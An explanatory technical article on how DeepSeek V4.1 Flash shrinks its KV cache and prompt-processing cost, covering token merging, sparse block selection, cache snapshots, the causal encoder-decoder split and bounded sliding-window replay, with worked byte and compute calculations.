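# How DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reduces memory use and serving cost

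## What is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and why does context take up memory?

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model released on 10 September 2026 by DeepSeek, an AI company founded in Hangzhou, China. It takes text and images as input, writes text, and can handle about one million tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can download and run it. On DeepSeek's own service, it replaced an earlier model, V4-Flash.

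DeepSeek presents V4.1 Flash largely as a cheaper way to work with long inputs. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) claimed that the model needs a quarter of the fast GPU memory that V4-Flash needed for stored context, and an eighth of the SSD storage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the GPU figure as 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek also reports that the model uses 8 billion of its parameters on each input token and 16 billion on each output token.

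The claimed memory savings apply to stored context, not to the model's weights. The weights take up roughly 511 GB, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the serving program vLLM. A million tokens of context, at 890 bytes each, take up 0.89 GB. V4.1 Flash is much bigger than its predecessor, V4-Flash. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram, while V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Someone who runs one short conversation on their own machine therefore needs more memory than before. The savings benefit those who serve many long conversations at once.

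### Keys, values and the cache

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, 40 of them in V4.1 Flash. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies a token's numbers by learned matrices and gets three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and a close match earns the matching token a high weight. The result is an average of the values under those weights. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the step for one new token in a form equivalent to this:

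output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the new token's query, K and V hold the keys and values of all tokens so far, and d is the length of one key. Softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. A layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, each called a "head".

The model uses a token's query only once, when it processes that token, but it uses the token's key and value again for every token that follows. The key and value never change, because no token attends to later text. Serving systems therefore store them in what is called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess a 100,000-token document for every word of its answer.

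The model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the input, many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. In decode, it writes the output, normally one token at a time, and adds each new token's key and value to the cache. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while decode mostly leaves them idle while data is fetched from memory. By Singh's calculation, an Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Decoding a single request with 16-bit weights uses about one operation per byte fetched.

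V4.1 Flash reduces the number of weights that each token needs by means of a mixture of experts. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 384 small networks, the experts, plus one that every token passes through. A router picks six of the 384 for each token. The weights that a token does use are the active parameters, which is how a model with 552 billion parameters can get by with 16 billion per output token. All 552 billion still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different experts. (The lower figure of 8 billion for input has another cause: most input tokens skip half of the layers.)

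The size of weights and cache entries also depends on the number format. A BF16 number takes 16 bits, or two bytes, while an FP8 number takes one byte and an FP4 number takes half a byte. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so FP4 formats add a shared scaling factor to each small group of numbers, which brings the average size to slightly more than half a byte per number.

### Where the cache sits, and why it outlives a request

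A server has several kinds of memory, and the fast kind is scarce. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of cache management, give these typical ranges:

| Memory | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), attached to the GPU | 40–192 GB per GPU | 1–5 TB per second |
| Host memory, attached to the server's ordinary processor | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes per server | Tens to hundreds of GB per second, less when a GPU reads it |
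| SSD | Terabytes to petabytes | Gigabytes per second |

While the model works on a request, the part of the cache that covers the whole context stays in HBM. DeepSeek calls this runtime KV. A copy that the service saves on SSD or in host memory for later requests is persistent KV. The claimed reductions are to a quarter for runtime KV and to an eighth for persistent KV.

Saving a copy is useful because the same text is sent repeatedly. DeepSeek's programming interface doesn't store conversations, so customers have to send the whole history again with each request, according to DeepSeek's guide *Multi-round Conversation*. In a chat, this happens with each user message. It happens far more often with an agent, a program in which the model works through a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a Python interpreter. Each tool result leads to a new request containing everything so far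 plus a few hundred new tokens.

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several DeepSeek co-authors, measured this on coding tasks. Runs averaged 157 rounds, with an average context of 32,700 tokens and only 429 new tokens per round, so about 98.7% of the input was text the system had already processed. At these averages, a single run submits about 5.1 million input tokens, of which about 67,000 are new.

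Without a saved cache, the service would run prefill on all 5.1 million tokens. With one, it loads the stored keys and values for the part it has already processed and runs prefill only on what is new. The loaded part counts as a cache hit, which DeepSeek bills at a much lower rate. The reused part must be a prefix, starting at the first token. Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so changing a word near the top of a document makes the saved entries for everything after it unusable. In the notation of DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a request consisting of A, B and C can reuse the entries saved from an earlier request consisting of A and B. For the same reason, an agent can reuse more of its cache if it appends to its history instead of editing it.

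### How many bytes a token takes

For standard attention the size of the cache follows from a short multiplication:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value for each token. "KV heads" is the number of key-value pairs that a layer keeps for one token, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Each token takes the same amount of memory, so the total cache grows in direct proportion to the length of the text.

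DeepSeek's first large model makes a good example. It dates from November 2023 and has 67 billion parameters. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek 67B Chat* lists 95 layers and grouped-query attention, a scheme in which several query heads share one key and value. Singh gives 8 KV heads of dimension 128 for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model of similar size that uses the same scheme. With those two values and two bytes per number, the 67B model comes to:

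2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes per token

DeepSeek claims that cache size fell 437-fold between the model it calls DeepSeek-V1 and V4.1 Flash. This figure evidently comes from dividing 389,120 by 890, which gives 437.2. The match is also good evidence that the 67B model shares Llama's two values.

At its maximum context of about 4,000 tokens, the 67B model's cache took up 1.6 GB. V4.1 Flash's cache for a million tokens takes up a little over half that much.

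Part of the 437-fold difference comes from using fewer bits per value. The older figure assumes two bytes per value, while V4.1 Flash stores these entries in FP4, which accounts for a factor of somewhat less than four. The 890 bytes also cover only what DeepSeek calls global KV, the entries that span the whole context. Each layer separately keeps ordinary keys and values for the last 128 tokens. These take up a fixed amount of memory, so they add little to the total in a long context but matter more in a short one.

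three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) gives a much larger ratio. It starts from the more than 130 TB that a million tokens would have required before 2022. That figure includes a table of attention scores that older software held in memory during the computation. A technique called FlashAttention eliminated the table years ago. For the cache alone, the reduction is 437-fold.

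### Why the size of the cache limits a service

A single request leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle during decode, so providers process many requests together. The chip can then fetch a weight once for all the requests in the group that need it. But each request still needs its own cache because, as Singh points out, it has its own context, and therefore its own keys and values to store and read. Once the weights are loaded, the number of requests that fit on a chip is at most the remaining HBM divided by the cache size of one request.

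Li and colleagues calculate this for a Llama-type model with 70 billion parameters, which stores about 320 KiB per token. One request with a context of 32,000 tokens needs about 10 GiB. A hundred such requests need close to 1 TiB, several times the HBM of any GPU in the table above, before counting any weights. At 890 bytes per token, the global KV for the same hundred requests would take about 2.9 GB. At that size, the cache is no longer the tightest limit, and the next one is likely to be the weights or the chip's computing speed.

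The persistent cache sits on cheap storage, but it is limited by data transfer, because the service has to move the saved history back to the GPUs in each round of an agent's work. Wu and colleagues found that in agent workloads the network connection to storage slowed the whole system while the GPUs were underused. A history of 32,700 tokens would require moving 12.7 GB per round at the 67B model's rate, and 29 MB at 890 bytes per token. Over a coding task of 157 rounds, the 67B model's traffic would total about 2 TB.

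### Three ways to shrink a cache

DeepSeek's engineers distinguish three ways to make a cache smaller. The savings multiply because the cache's size is a product of factors, so halving the cache in each of the three ways reduces it to an eighth of its original size.

The first is to make each entry smaller. Grouped-query attention does this by using fewer KV heads. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads but only 8 KV heads, so it stores an eighth of what it otherwise would. DeepSeek went further with V2, in which each layer stores a single list of 576 numbers per token that all heads share. Singh puts V2 at 69,120 bytes per token in BF16. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives 70,272 for a V3-class model, which has one more layer, so that generation did not reduce memory per token further. Narrower number formats also shrink each entry, without changing how many numbers it holds.

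A model can also keep fewer entries for the same text by merging the entries for every few tokens into one. Merging four tokens at a time cuts the cache to a quarter of its size, but loses detail because the model can no longer look up each of the four separately.

The remaining way to save memory is to have fewer layers that store anything for the whole context. Some models replace most of their attention layers with cheaper ones. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that this cache takes 65,536 bytes per token in BF16. It would take 262,144 bytes if all 64 layers kept one. Other models let a layer read the keys and values that an earlier layer stored. V4.1 Flash gets the largest part of its saving from this sharing. It merges at most two tokens together, whereas V4-Flash relied heavily on merging.

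## How did the earlier V4-Flash store context, and what was still expensive?

V4-Flash saved memory mainly by merging tokens, storing one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. DeepSeek released the model as a preview in April 2026, alongside the larger V4-Pro. A July update added new fine-tuning but didn't change the architecture, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The April technical report therefore still describes the design that V4.1 Flash replaced.

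V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for every input and output token. Each of its 43 layers has sliding-window attention (SWA), which covers only the 128 most recent tokens. The first two layers use only SWA. The other 41 also attend to the whole context, in one of two ways. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges tokens four at a time and reads a selection of the merged entries, while Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges 128 tokens at a time and reads every merged entry. The two types alternate, starting and ending with CSA, so there are 21 CSA layers and 20 HCA layers.

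### Merging tokens in a CSA layer

A token reaches a CSA layer as a list of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies this list by learned matrices to get two candidate entries, a and b, of 512 numbers each, along with a score for every number in each candidate. Candidate a goes into the entry for the token's own block of four tokens, and candidate b goes into the entry for the next block.

Each stored entry therefore combines eight candidates. Counting tokens from 0, the entry for tokens 4 to 7 combines their own a candidates with the b candidates of tokens 0 to 3. The entry after it combines the a candidates of tokens 8 to 11 with the b candidates of tokens 4 to 7. In a slightly simplified form of the equation in *DeepSeek-V4*:

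entry i = Σ Sᵃⱼ ⊙ Cᵃⱼ (tokens j in block i) + Σ Sᵇⱼ ⊙ Cᵇⱼ (tokens j in block i − 1)

Cᵃ and Cᵇ are the candidates, Sᵃ and Sᵇ are their weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The layer computes the weights with a separate softmax over the eight scores for each of the 512 places in the list, so an entry can take one number mostly from token 4 and the next mostly from token 7. The scores also include a learned bias for each token position in the block. The first block has no predecessor, so its entry uses only its own four tokens.

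The overlap requires some extra computation but no extra storage, since there is still one entry for every four tokens. Without it, tokens 3 and 4 would be in separate entries that share no tokens, as the engineer yiliu30 explains in a blog post on the V4 cache.

The finished entry serves as both key and value, and all 64 query heads share it. In the formula for standard attention, this removes the factor of 2 and reduces the number of KV heads to one. Using one entry for both also complicates rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks a token's position by rotating some of the numbers in its key through an angle that depends on the position. RoPE rotates queries in the same way, so the match between a query and a key depends only on the distance between them. Values normally stay unrotated, but here the value is the rotated key, so the attention output depends on where in the text each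 entry stood. The vLLM developers show that rotating the output back by the query's own angle fixes this by leaving only the dependence on distance. V4-Flash applies the rotation to the last 64 of the entry's 512 numbers.

### Choosing which entries to read

A million tokens produce 250,000 merged entries in each CSA layer. Attending to all of them would be slow, so the layer first ranks them with a small scoring component called the indexer, which DeepSeek had already used in its previous model, V3.2. The indexer has its own key for each block of four tokens, made by the same overlapping merge but containing only 128 numbers.

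For the token it is processing, the layer computes 64 indexer queries of 128 numbers each, one per indexer head, and a weight for each head. The score of block s for token t is then:

I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) · ReLU( q(t, h) · k(s) )

Here q(t, h) is the query of head h, k(s) is the block's indexer key, and w(t, h) is the head's weight. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a head whose query doesn't match the key adds nothing to the score. Suppose there were only two heads, with query-key products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8. The score would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5.

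The layer keeps only the 512 blocks with the highest scores. Scoring an entry takes a quarter of the multiplications that the main attention heads would need, because the indexer's lists are a quarter as long. The indexer can also use less precise numbers because, as yiliu30 notes, the scores only have to put the blocks in the right order. V4-Flash therefore stores and multiplies the indexer's queries and keys in FP4.

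The 512 selected blocks cover 2,048 tokens. The layer reads every entry in a shorter text, but only about 0.2% of them at a million tokens. V3.2 selected 2,048 individual tokens, according to vLLM, so V4-Flash covers the same amount of text with a quarter of the entries. The work of ranking blocks still grows with the text, because each of the 21 indexers scores every earlier block for every new token.

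A token can only use blocks that were complete before it, because an unfinished block would include later tokens that the model is being trained to predict. This leaves a gap just before the current token, where the most relevant words often are. The sliding window fills it with ordinary, unmerged entries for the last 128 tokens. The layer then runs attention once over both sets, at most 512 + 128 = 640 entries. DeepSeek also adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights no longer have to add up to one and a head can contribute almost nothing.

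DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens. It introduced this selection when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, starting with a short stage to prepare the indexer.

### What HCA does differently

An HCA layer merges tokens with the same kind of learned weights, but each token produces only one candidate and the blocks don't overlap. Each block of 128 tokens becomes one entry of 512 numbers. The layer has no indexer to rank the entries. A million tokens leave about 7,800 entries, and reading them all takes less work than ranking them first, according to yiliu30.

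The sliding window matters even more in HCA layers. Token 100, for instance, has no complete block before it, so without the window it could not attend to any earlier text. The window is as long as a block, so it always reaches back at least to the last complete block.

Yiliu30 interprets the alternating layers as a way to view the text both in detail and broadly, much as some image models process a picture at several scales. Some evidence suggests that the model copes well with the loss of detail. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, the base version of V4-Flash scored 44.7, while the base version of V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 40.2. But DeepSeek also changed the training data between the two models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

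### Adding up the bytes

*DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give a size in bytes per token, but the published configuration is detailed enough to calculate one. Of the 512 numbers in a main entry, 448 are in FP8, while the 64 rotated numbers stay in BF16 and so take 128 bytes. vLLM (2025) described the same split in V3.2, where the rotated part kept its higher precision for the sake of accuracy. The FP8 numbers also need seven one-byte scaling factors, one for every 64 numbers, and a padding byte rounds off the entry:

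448 + 128 + 7 + 1 = 584 bytes

Yiliu30 and another engineer, tom-jerr, both found this layout in code for running the model. An indexer key has 128 numbers in FP4, which take 64 bytes. The format, MXFP4, adds one scaling byte for every 32 numbers, so the key comes to 68 bytes. The per-token total follows from dividing each entry by the number of tokens that share it:

| Stored item | Layers | Bytes per entry | Tokens per entry | Bytes per token, all layers |
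|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA main entries | 21 | 584 | 4 | 3,066 |
| CSA indexer keys | 21 | 68 | 4 | 357 |
| HCA main entries | 20 | 584 | 128 | 91 |
| Total | | | | 3,514 |

The global KV cache for a million tokens therefore takes up about 3.5 GB, and the CSA layers account for 97% of that. If all 41 layers used CSA, the total would be nearly 6,700 bytes per token, so using HCA in every other layer almost halved the cache.

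DeepSeek has published several ratios that can be used to check this estimate. Two compare the V4 models with V3.2. According to vLLM, V3.2's main entry took 656 bytes per token in each layer. Adding a 132-byte FP8 indexer key to each of its 61 layers brings the total to about 48,000 bytes per token. The same method gives about 5,030 bytes per token for V4-Pro, which has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. Another comparison uses a conventional BF16 cache with 8 KV heads of dimension 128. The comparison with V4.1 Flash comes from the chart of model generations in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

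| Comparison | By this arithmetic | According to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash ÷ V4.1 Flash (890 bytes) | 3.9 | about 4 |
| V4-Flash ÷ V3.2 | 7.3% | 7% |
| V4-Pro ÷ V3.2 | 10.5% | 10% |
| V4-Flash ÷ conventional cache, 43 layers | 2.0% | about 2% |

The close agreement also suggests that DeepSeek's figures are based on indexer keys stored in FP4. Some versions of the serving software store them in FP8, at 132 bytes each, but the ratios to V3.2 would then be about 8% and 11.5%, which fit DeepSeek's figures less well.

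vLLM and yiliu30 both give a much larger figure in their accounts of V4, 9.6 GiB for a million tokens. That figure is for V4-Pro with every number stored in BF16. V4-Pro needs about half as much in the formats that DeepSeek uses.

### Saving the cache on disk

The service writes all the merged entries to disk, and a later request that begins with the same text loads them through the last complete block. DeepSeek doesn't save the unmerged values of an unfinished block, so the model has to process the few tokens in that block again.

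The sliding window takes only about 3.2 MB while a request is running (128 tokens × 43 layers × 584 bytes per entry), but it is harder to save. To resume from a saved text, the model needs the window as it stood where the reused part ends, and a later request may diverge from the saved text at any token. Keeping sliding-window entries for every token would take 43 × 584 = 25,112 bytes per token, which is eight times the size of the merged main entries. DeepSeek reports the same ratio.

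*DeepSeek-V4* describes three strategies that trade disk space against computation. Full SWA caching saves the entries for every token, so nothing needs recomputing after a cache hit, but the service writes far more data than it reads back. For a history of 32,700 tokens, the average in the coding tasks that Wu and colleagues measured, it would write about 820 MB of SWA entries. After a cache hit, it would read only the entries for the last 128 tokens, or 0.4% of what it wrote.

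With periodic checkpointing, the service saves a snapshot of the window every p tokens. After a cache hit, it loads the last snapshot before the end of the reused text and reprocesses the reused tokens that follow it. A larger p reduces storage but requires more computation. At p = 4,096, for example, the snapshots would add about 785 bytes per token, and a cache hit at a random point would require reprocessing about 2,000 tokens on average.

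Zero SWA caching doesn't save the window and rebuilds it by replaying the text. This requires far more than 128 tokens of work. To compute a token's exact state in the top layer, the model needs the states of the 128 tokens before it in the layer below. Each of those needs another 128 tokens of history one layer further down, and so on. DeepSeek therefore puts the replay at 128 tokens per layer, or 128 × 43 = 5,504 tokens for V4-Flash. The model doesn't have to go back further because it can load the merged entries for the older text from disk. A typical round in those coding tasks added only 429 new tokens, so the replay would be about 13 times as much work as the new input.

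According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek's production system saved one snapshot at the end of each prompt, so a user could ask for a new answer to the same question, and another at the end of each output, so the conversation could continue.

### The costs that remained

V4-Flash's cache was a fourteenth the size of V3.2's, and most of what remained was repetition across layers. Each of the 41 layers with global attention kept its own entries for the same text, and each of the 21 CSA layers also kept its own indexer keys. Merging more tokens in the HCA layers would have saved almost no memory, because those layers took up only 91 of the 3,514 bytes. If the CSA layers had merged more tokens, the model would have lost its most detailed record of distant text. V4.1 Flash's attention design, CSA2, instead lets layers share entries.

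Processing input also took a lot of computation. A layer makes its cache entries from its own version of each token, which exists only after the token has passed through all the layers below. To fill the cache, every new input token therefore had to pass through all 43 layers and use the full 13 billion active parameters. Most of the work in the top layers served only to fill the cache, since the model needs a prediction only after the last input token. In the coding tasks, about 67,000 tokens per run needed this full processing even when every cache lookup succeeded.

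The window snapshots took up nearly half of the cache saved on disk. Each snapshot was as large as the global KV for about 915 tokens, so their share was highest in conversations with short turns. For example, a round with 429 new tokens added 1.5 MB of global KV and two snapshots totaling 6.4 MB. DeepSeek found it too expensive in production to rely on the exact replay instead of saving snapshots.

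## How does V4.1 Flash read a prompt with about half the computation?

V4.1 Flash sends most input tokens through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. In V4-Flash, every input token had to pass through all the layers to fill the cache. In V4.1 Flash, layers 21 to 40 take their global KV from the output of layer 20, so the model can fill this part of the cache without running those layers.

DeepSeek calls the design the Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED). The first 20 layers are the encoder, and the other 20 are the decoder. The encoder is causal, which means that tokens attend only to earlier text. An agent can therefore append to its history and reuse the saved cache. In older encoder-decoder models, input tokens could also attend to later text. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models can't reuse a saved prefix, because new text at the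 end changes the encoder's output for everything before it.

### Filling the decoder's cache from layer 20

For a decoder layer l, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives two projections:

Cₗ = H₂₀ Wₗᴷⱽ and Zₗ = H₂₀ Wₗᶻ, for l > 20

H₂₀ is the output of layer 20, a list of 5,120 numbers for each token. The two W's are learned matrices in layer l. Cₗ holds the KV entries, and Zₗ holds the scores that a layer uses to merge several tokens into one entry. The decoder of V4.1 Flash stores one entry per token, so only Cₗ matters.

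The projection takes very little computation. Each entry has 512 numbers, so its matrix has 5,120 × 512, or about 2.6 million, weights. Running a token through a whole decoder layer uses roughly 400 million weights.

The equation allows each decoder layer to have its own projection, but the released model uses only one. Layer 21 projects the global KV, and the other 19 decoder layers read those entries.

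Take a prompt of 10,000 tokens, none of which the service has processed before:

1. All 10,000 tokens pass through layers 1 to 20. The encoder stores its own global KV on the way, and each layer keeps local keys and values for the last 128 tokens.
2. The model applies layer 21's projection to the layer-20 output of every token. This fills the decoder's global KV for the whole prompt.
3. The last 128 tokens continue through layers 21 to 40, and each of these layers stores local keys and values for them. The other 9,872 tokens never enter the decoder in full.
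4. The output of layer 40 for the last prompt token gives the probabilities from which the service picks the first output token.
5. The first output token then enters at layer 1 and passes through all 40 layers. It adds its own entries to the caches of both halves, and its result at layer 40 gives the second output token.

The model repeats the last step for every further output token. The shortcut doesn't work during decoding, because the model needs a result from layer 40 for each token it writes. It doesn't work during pre-training either, because the model has to predict the next token at every position in the text.

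### What DeepSeek took from YOCO

The shortcut comes from an earlier design called YOCO, which DeepSeek names as its inspiration. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Cache Once*, split a model into two halves. The lower half uses a type of attention whose cache has a fixed size, such as a sliding window. The output of the middle layer then goes through one pair of matrices:

K = LN(H) Wᴷ and V = LN(H) Wⱽ

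LN is a normalization step, and H is the middle layer's output. All the upper layers read this one set of keys and values and store none of their own. Prefill can therefore stop at the middle layer for every input token except the last, without changing the model's output.

Sun and colleagues cut prefill for a 512,000-token input from 180 seconds to less than 6. Skipping half the layers explains only a factor of two, and the rest comes from attention in the lower half that needs less computation. *YOCO++* (2026) reports that YOCO only halved prefill time on an Nvidia H20 GPU compared with a standard Transformer, in which every layer keeps its own full cache. YOCO also had a higher loss and lower accuracy than the standard Transformer when both were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas Sun and colleagues had found the two designs about equally good at sizes from 160 million to 13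 billion parameters.

CED stores more than YOCO. Its encoder isn't limited to a fixed-size cache, and 18 of the 20 encoder layers in V4.1 Flash can attend to the whole context. CED also allows a separate projection for each decoder layer, whereas YOCO shares one across layers. Each CED decoder layer computes its own local keys and values for the sliding window, which YOCO's upper layers don't have.

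Some independent evidence suggests that global attention in the encoder helps. In *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models of about 150 million parameters. One followed the CED layout, and another used only sliding windows in its lower half, as YOCO can. They measured prediction error on long documents in bits per byte. With 128 to 255 tokens of context, the YOCO-style model's error was 0.009 lower than a standard Transformer's, but beyond 1,024 tokens it was only 0.003 lower. The CED model's error stayed about 0.006 lower throughout. These models read at most 2,048 tokens, so the result may not hold for a context of a million.

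Other researchers have added similar shortcuts to existing models. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists several, including SwiftKV, which computes the upper layers' keys and values from an earlier layer's output after some fine-tuning of the upper projections. DeepSeek instead trained V4.1 Flash with the split from the start.

### Rebuilding the decoder's local window

V4.1 Flash can't simply stop at layer 20, as YOCO can at its middle layer, because of the decoder's local keys and values. Each decoder layer computes them from its own input, so they exist only for tokens that have gone through the decoder. The first output tokens need them because their sliding windows reach back into the prompt. DeepSeek never saves the decoder's local state for later requests, so the service has to recompute it at every prefill, even when the rest of the cache is available.

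Exact rebuilding has the same chain of dependencies as V4-Flash's window replay, which reaches 128 tokens further back for each layer. DeepSeek calculates that 20 decoder layers would require running 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens through the decoder. This adds little to a long new prompt, but it is several times the length of a typical tool result.

DeepSeek's solution is SWA Bounded Replay, which processes only the last 128 tokens and leaves out all local context before them. If the replay starts at position s, a token at position i attends to local keys in this range:

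from max(s, i − W + 1) to i, where W = 128

Suppose the prompt has 100,000 tokens, numbered from 0. The replay then starts at position 99,872, where the token's local attention covers only itself. The token at 99,900 attends to 29 positions instead of the usual 128. Only the final token, at 99,999, has a full window, and the states in that window are approximate.

The limit applies only to local attention. The replayed tokens can still attend to the decoder's global KV, which covers the whole prompt and comes directly from layer 20. A token missing some of its local neighbours can therefore attend to them through their global entries if the indexer selects them.

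DeepSeek had reason to expect such a short replay to be enough, because earlier research had found that stacked sliding windows use much less text in practice than the 2,560 tokens they can reach in theory. DeepSeek reports a negligible effect on response quality, and it simulated the replay during post-training so that the model could adapt to it. The replayed entries leave the window after 128 output tokens, although states computed from them may carry some of the error further. DeepSeek applies the same rule in the encoder when the window state for a saved prefix is missing.

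*DeepSeek V4 1*, the guide for the serving program SGLang, says that decoder replay is now on by default in most supported setups, but warns that the results are not numerically equal to those of a full prefill. SGLang still runs the whole prompt through the upper layers when a user asks for the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, since those need a result from layer 40 at every position. Developers can also turn replay off for reinforcement learning, where the serving program's probabilities have to match the training program's.

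### The saving for a long prompt and a short one

A simple measure of prefill work is the token-layer, which is one token passing through one layer. The table compares a 40-layer model without the shortcut against CED with each kind of replay.

| Request | All 40 layers | CED, exact replay | CED, bounded replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens, nothing saved | 4,000,000 | 2,051,200 | 2,002,560 |
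| 500 new tokens after a long saved prefix | 20,000 | 61,200 | 12,560 |

For the long prompt, the encoder does 100,000 × 20 = 2 million token-layers of work. Bounded replay adds 128 × 20 = 2,560, and exact replay adds 2,560 × 20 = 51,200. Either way, the total is about half of the 4 million token-layers that the full 40 layers would need.

Bounded replay is essential for the short request. The encoder needs only 500 × 20 = 10,000 token-layers, so the total would be about five times as large with exact replay as with bounded replay. Exact replay would also take about three times as much computation as running the 500 new tokens through all 40 layers, so CED would add more computation than it saved. Agents often make requests of about this size, as in the coding tasks that Wu and colleagues measured.

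The figure of 61,200 leaves out some computation. Exact replay would also need the layer-20 outputs for 2,060 tokens of the saved prefix. The service would have to recompute these outputs because it stores only cache entries for those tokens.

The figure is too high in another respect, because exact replay doesn't need all 2,560 tokens in every layer. Leng and colleagues describe a proof by another researcher, Xian, that each higher layer can process a shorter stretch of text and still give the exact result. If the stretch shrinks by 128 tokens per layer, the decoder's share is 128 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 26,880 token-layers. Adding the encoder's 10,000 makes the total still about three times that of bounded replay.

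The bounded version adds a fixed amount of computation, so the saving disappears for very short inputs. With 128 new tokens, the encoder and the replay together take as much computation as sending the new tokens through all 40 layers, and with fewer tokens they take more.

Measured savings are smaller than these counts imply. *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), a post by LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, reports tests on batches of eight prompts with 8,000 tokens each. Decoder replay increased the number of input tokens processed per second by 56% on eight H200 GPUs and by 37% on four GB300s.

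Part of the difference comes from how SGLang implements the split. It runs layer 21 in full on every input token, although the later layers need only the global KV that layer 21 produces, so an input token passes through 21 layers. Leng and colleagues used SGLang to time single prompts on H200 GPUs, with the decoder running either on the whole prompt or on the last 128 tokens. The middle column gives the speedup that a count of layers would predict for SGLang's version:

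| Prompt length (tokens) | Speedup from layer count | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| 2,000 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| 4,000 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 16,000 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| 64,000 | 1.90 | 1.75 |

The gap between the two columns is widest at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and narrows for longer prompts. Part of it may come from a fixed overhead per request that doesn't depend on the number of layers, since that overhead is a smaller share of prefill time for a long prompt. The encoder may also be slower than the decoder for the same number of layers. For example, both of the model's Engram lookups are in the encoder, so skipping the decoder doesn't avoid them. The shortcut cut prefill time by 43% at 64,000 tokens, so "about half" is fair for long prompts, but it cut the time by only about a quarter at 512 tokens.

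### Cheaper input, more expensive output

Compared with its predecessor, V4.1 Flash uses fewer parameters per input token but more per output token:

| | V4-Flash | V4.1 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters per input token | 13 billion | 8 billion | −38% |
| Active parameters per output token | 13 billion | 16 billion | +23% |

CED let DeepSeek nearly double the size of the main network and still use less computation to read a prompt than V4-Flash did. Without CED, the new model would use 16 billion parameters on every token, and reading a prompt would take more computation than it did with V4-Flash.

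The 8 billion figure applies to long prompts because it leaves out the replay, which sends 128 tokens through the decoder and uses another 8 billion parameters for each. With 500 new tokens, the replay raises the average to about 10 billion parameters per token. Below roughly 200 new tokens, the average is higher than V4-Flash's 13 billion.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a workload reads and writes. The examples below multiply active parameters by tokens, with the replay included, and count only input that is not already in the cache:

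| Example | New input tokens | Output tokens | V4-Flash | V4.1 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a long document | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,313 trillion | 817 trillion | −38% |
| One round of an agent's work | 500 | 100 | 7.8 trillion | 6.6 trillion | −15% |
| Long reasoning from a short question | 500 | 5,000 | 71.5 trillion | 85.0 trillion | +19% |

V4.1 Flash saves the most computation when it reads a lot of new text and writes little, as in summarizing documents, searching a large codebase or reading long web pages. It also saves computation for agents if their tool results are more than a few hundred tokens long. Agents benefit most when the saved cache is missing, because the service then has to process the whole history again. DeepSeek gives this case as its motive for the design. The model needs more computation than before when it reasons at length about a short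 question. Ignoring the replay, this happens once it writes more than about 1.7 tokens for each new token it reads.

These totals are only a rough guide to cost. They leave out the computation for attention itself, which grows with context length. They also count input and output tokens equally, although decode uses a chip's arithmetic units much less efficiently than prefill does.

### CED by itself doesn't shrink the cache

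Skipping most of the prompt in the decoder does not by itself reduce how much the decoder stores about it, as *Context Compaction for World Models* (Tirmazi, 2026) shows. In the general form of CED, every decoder layer uses its own projection to compute keys and values for every token from the middle layer. These take up as much space as if each layer had computed them from its own input. For a model with N layers that each store a key and a value of D numbers per token, the cache for n tokens holds 2 × N × n × D numbers with or without CED.

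According to Tirmazi's analysis, prefill work in a standard model with N layers grows as N × n² for a prompt of n tokens, because each layer compares every token with all the earlier ones. CED reduces this work because only the encoder layers make all these comparisons. The decoder layers need one projection per token plus a pass for the final token.

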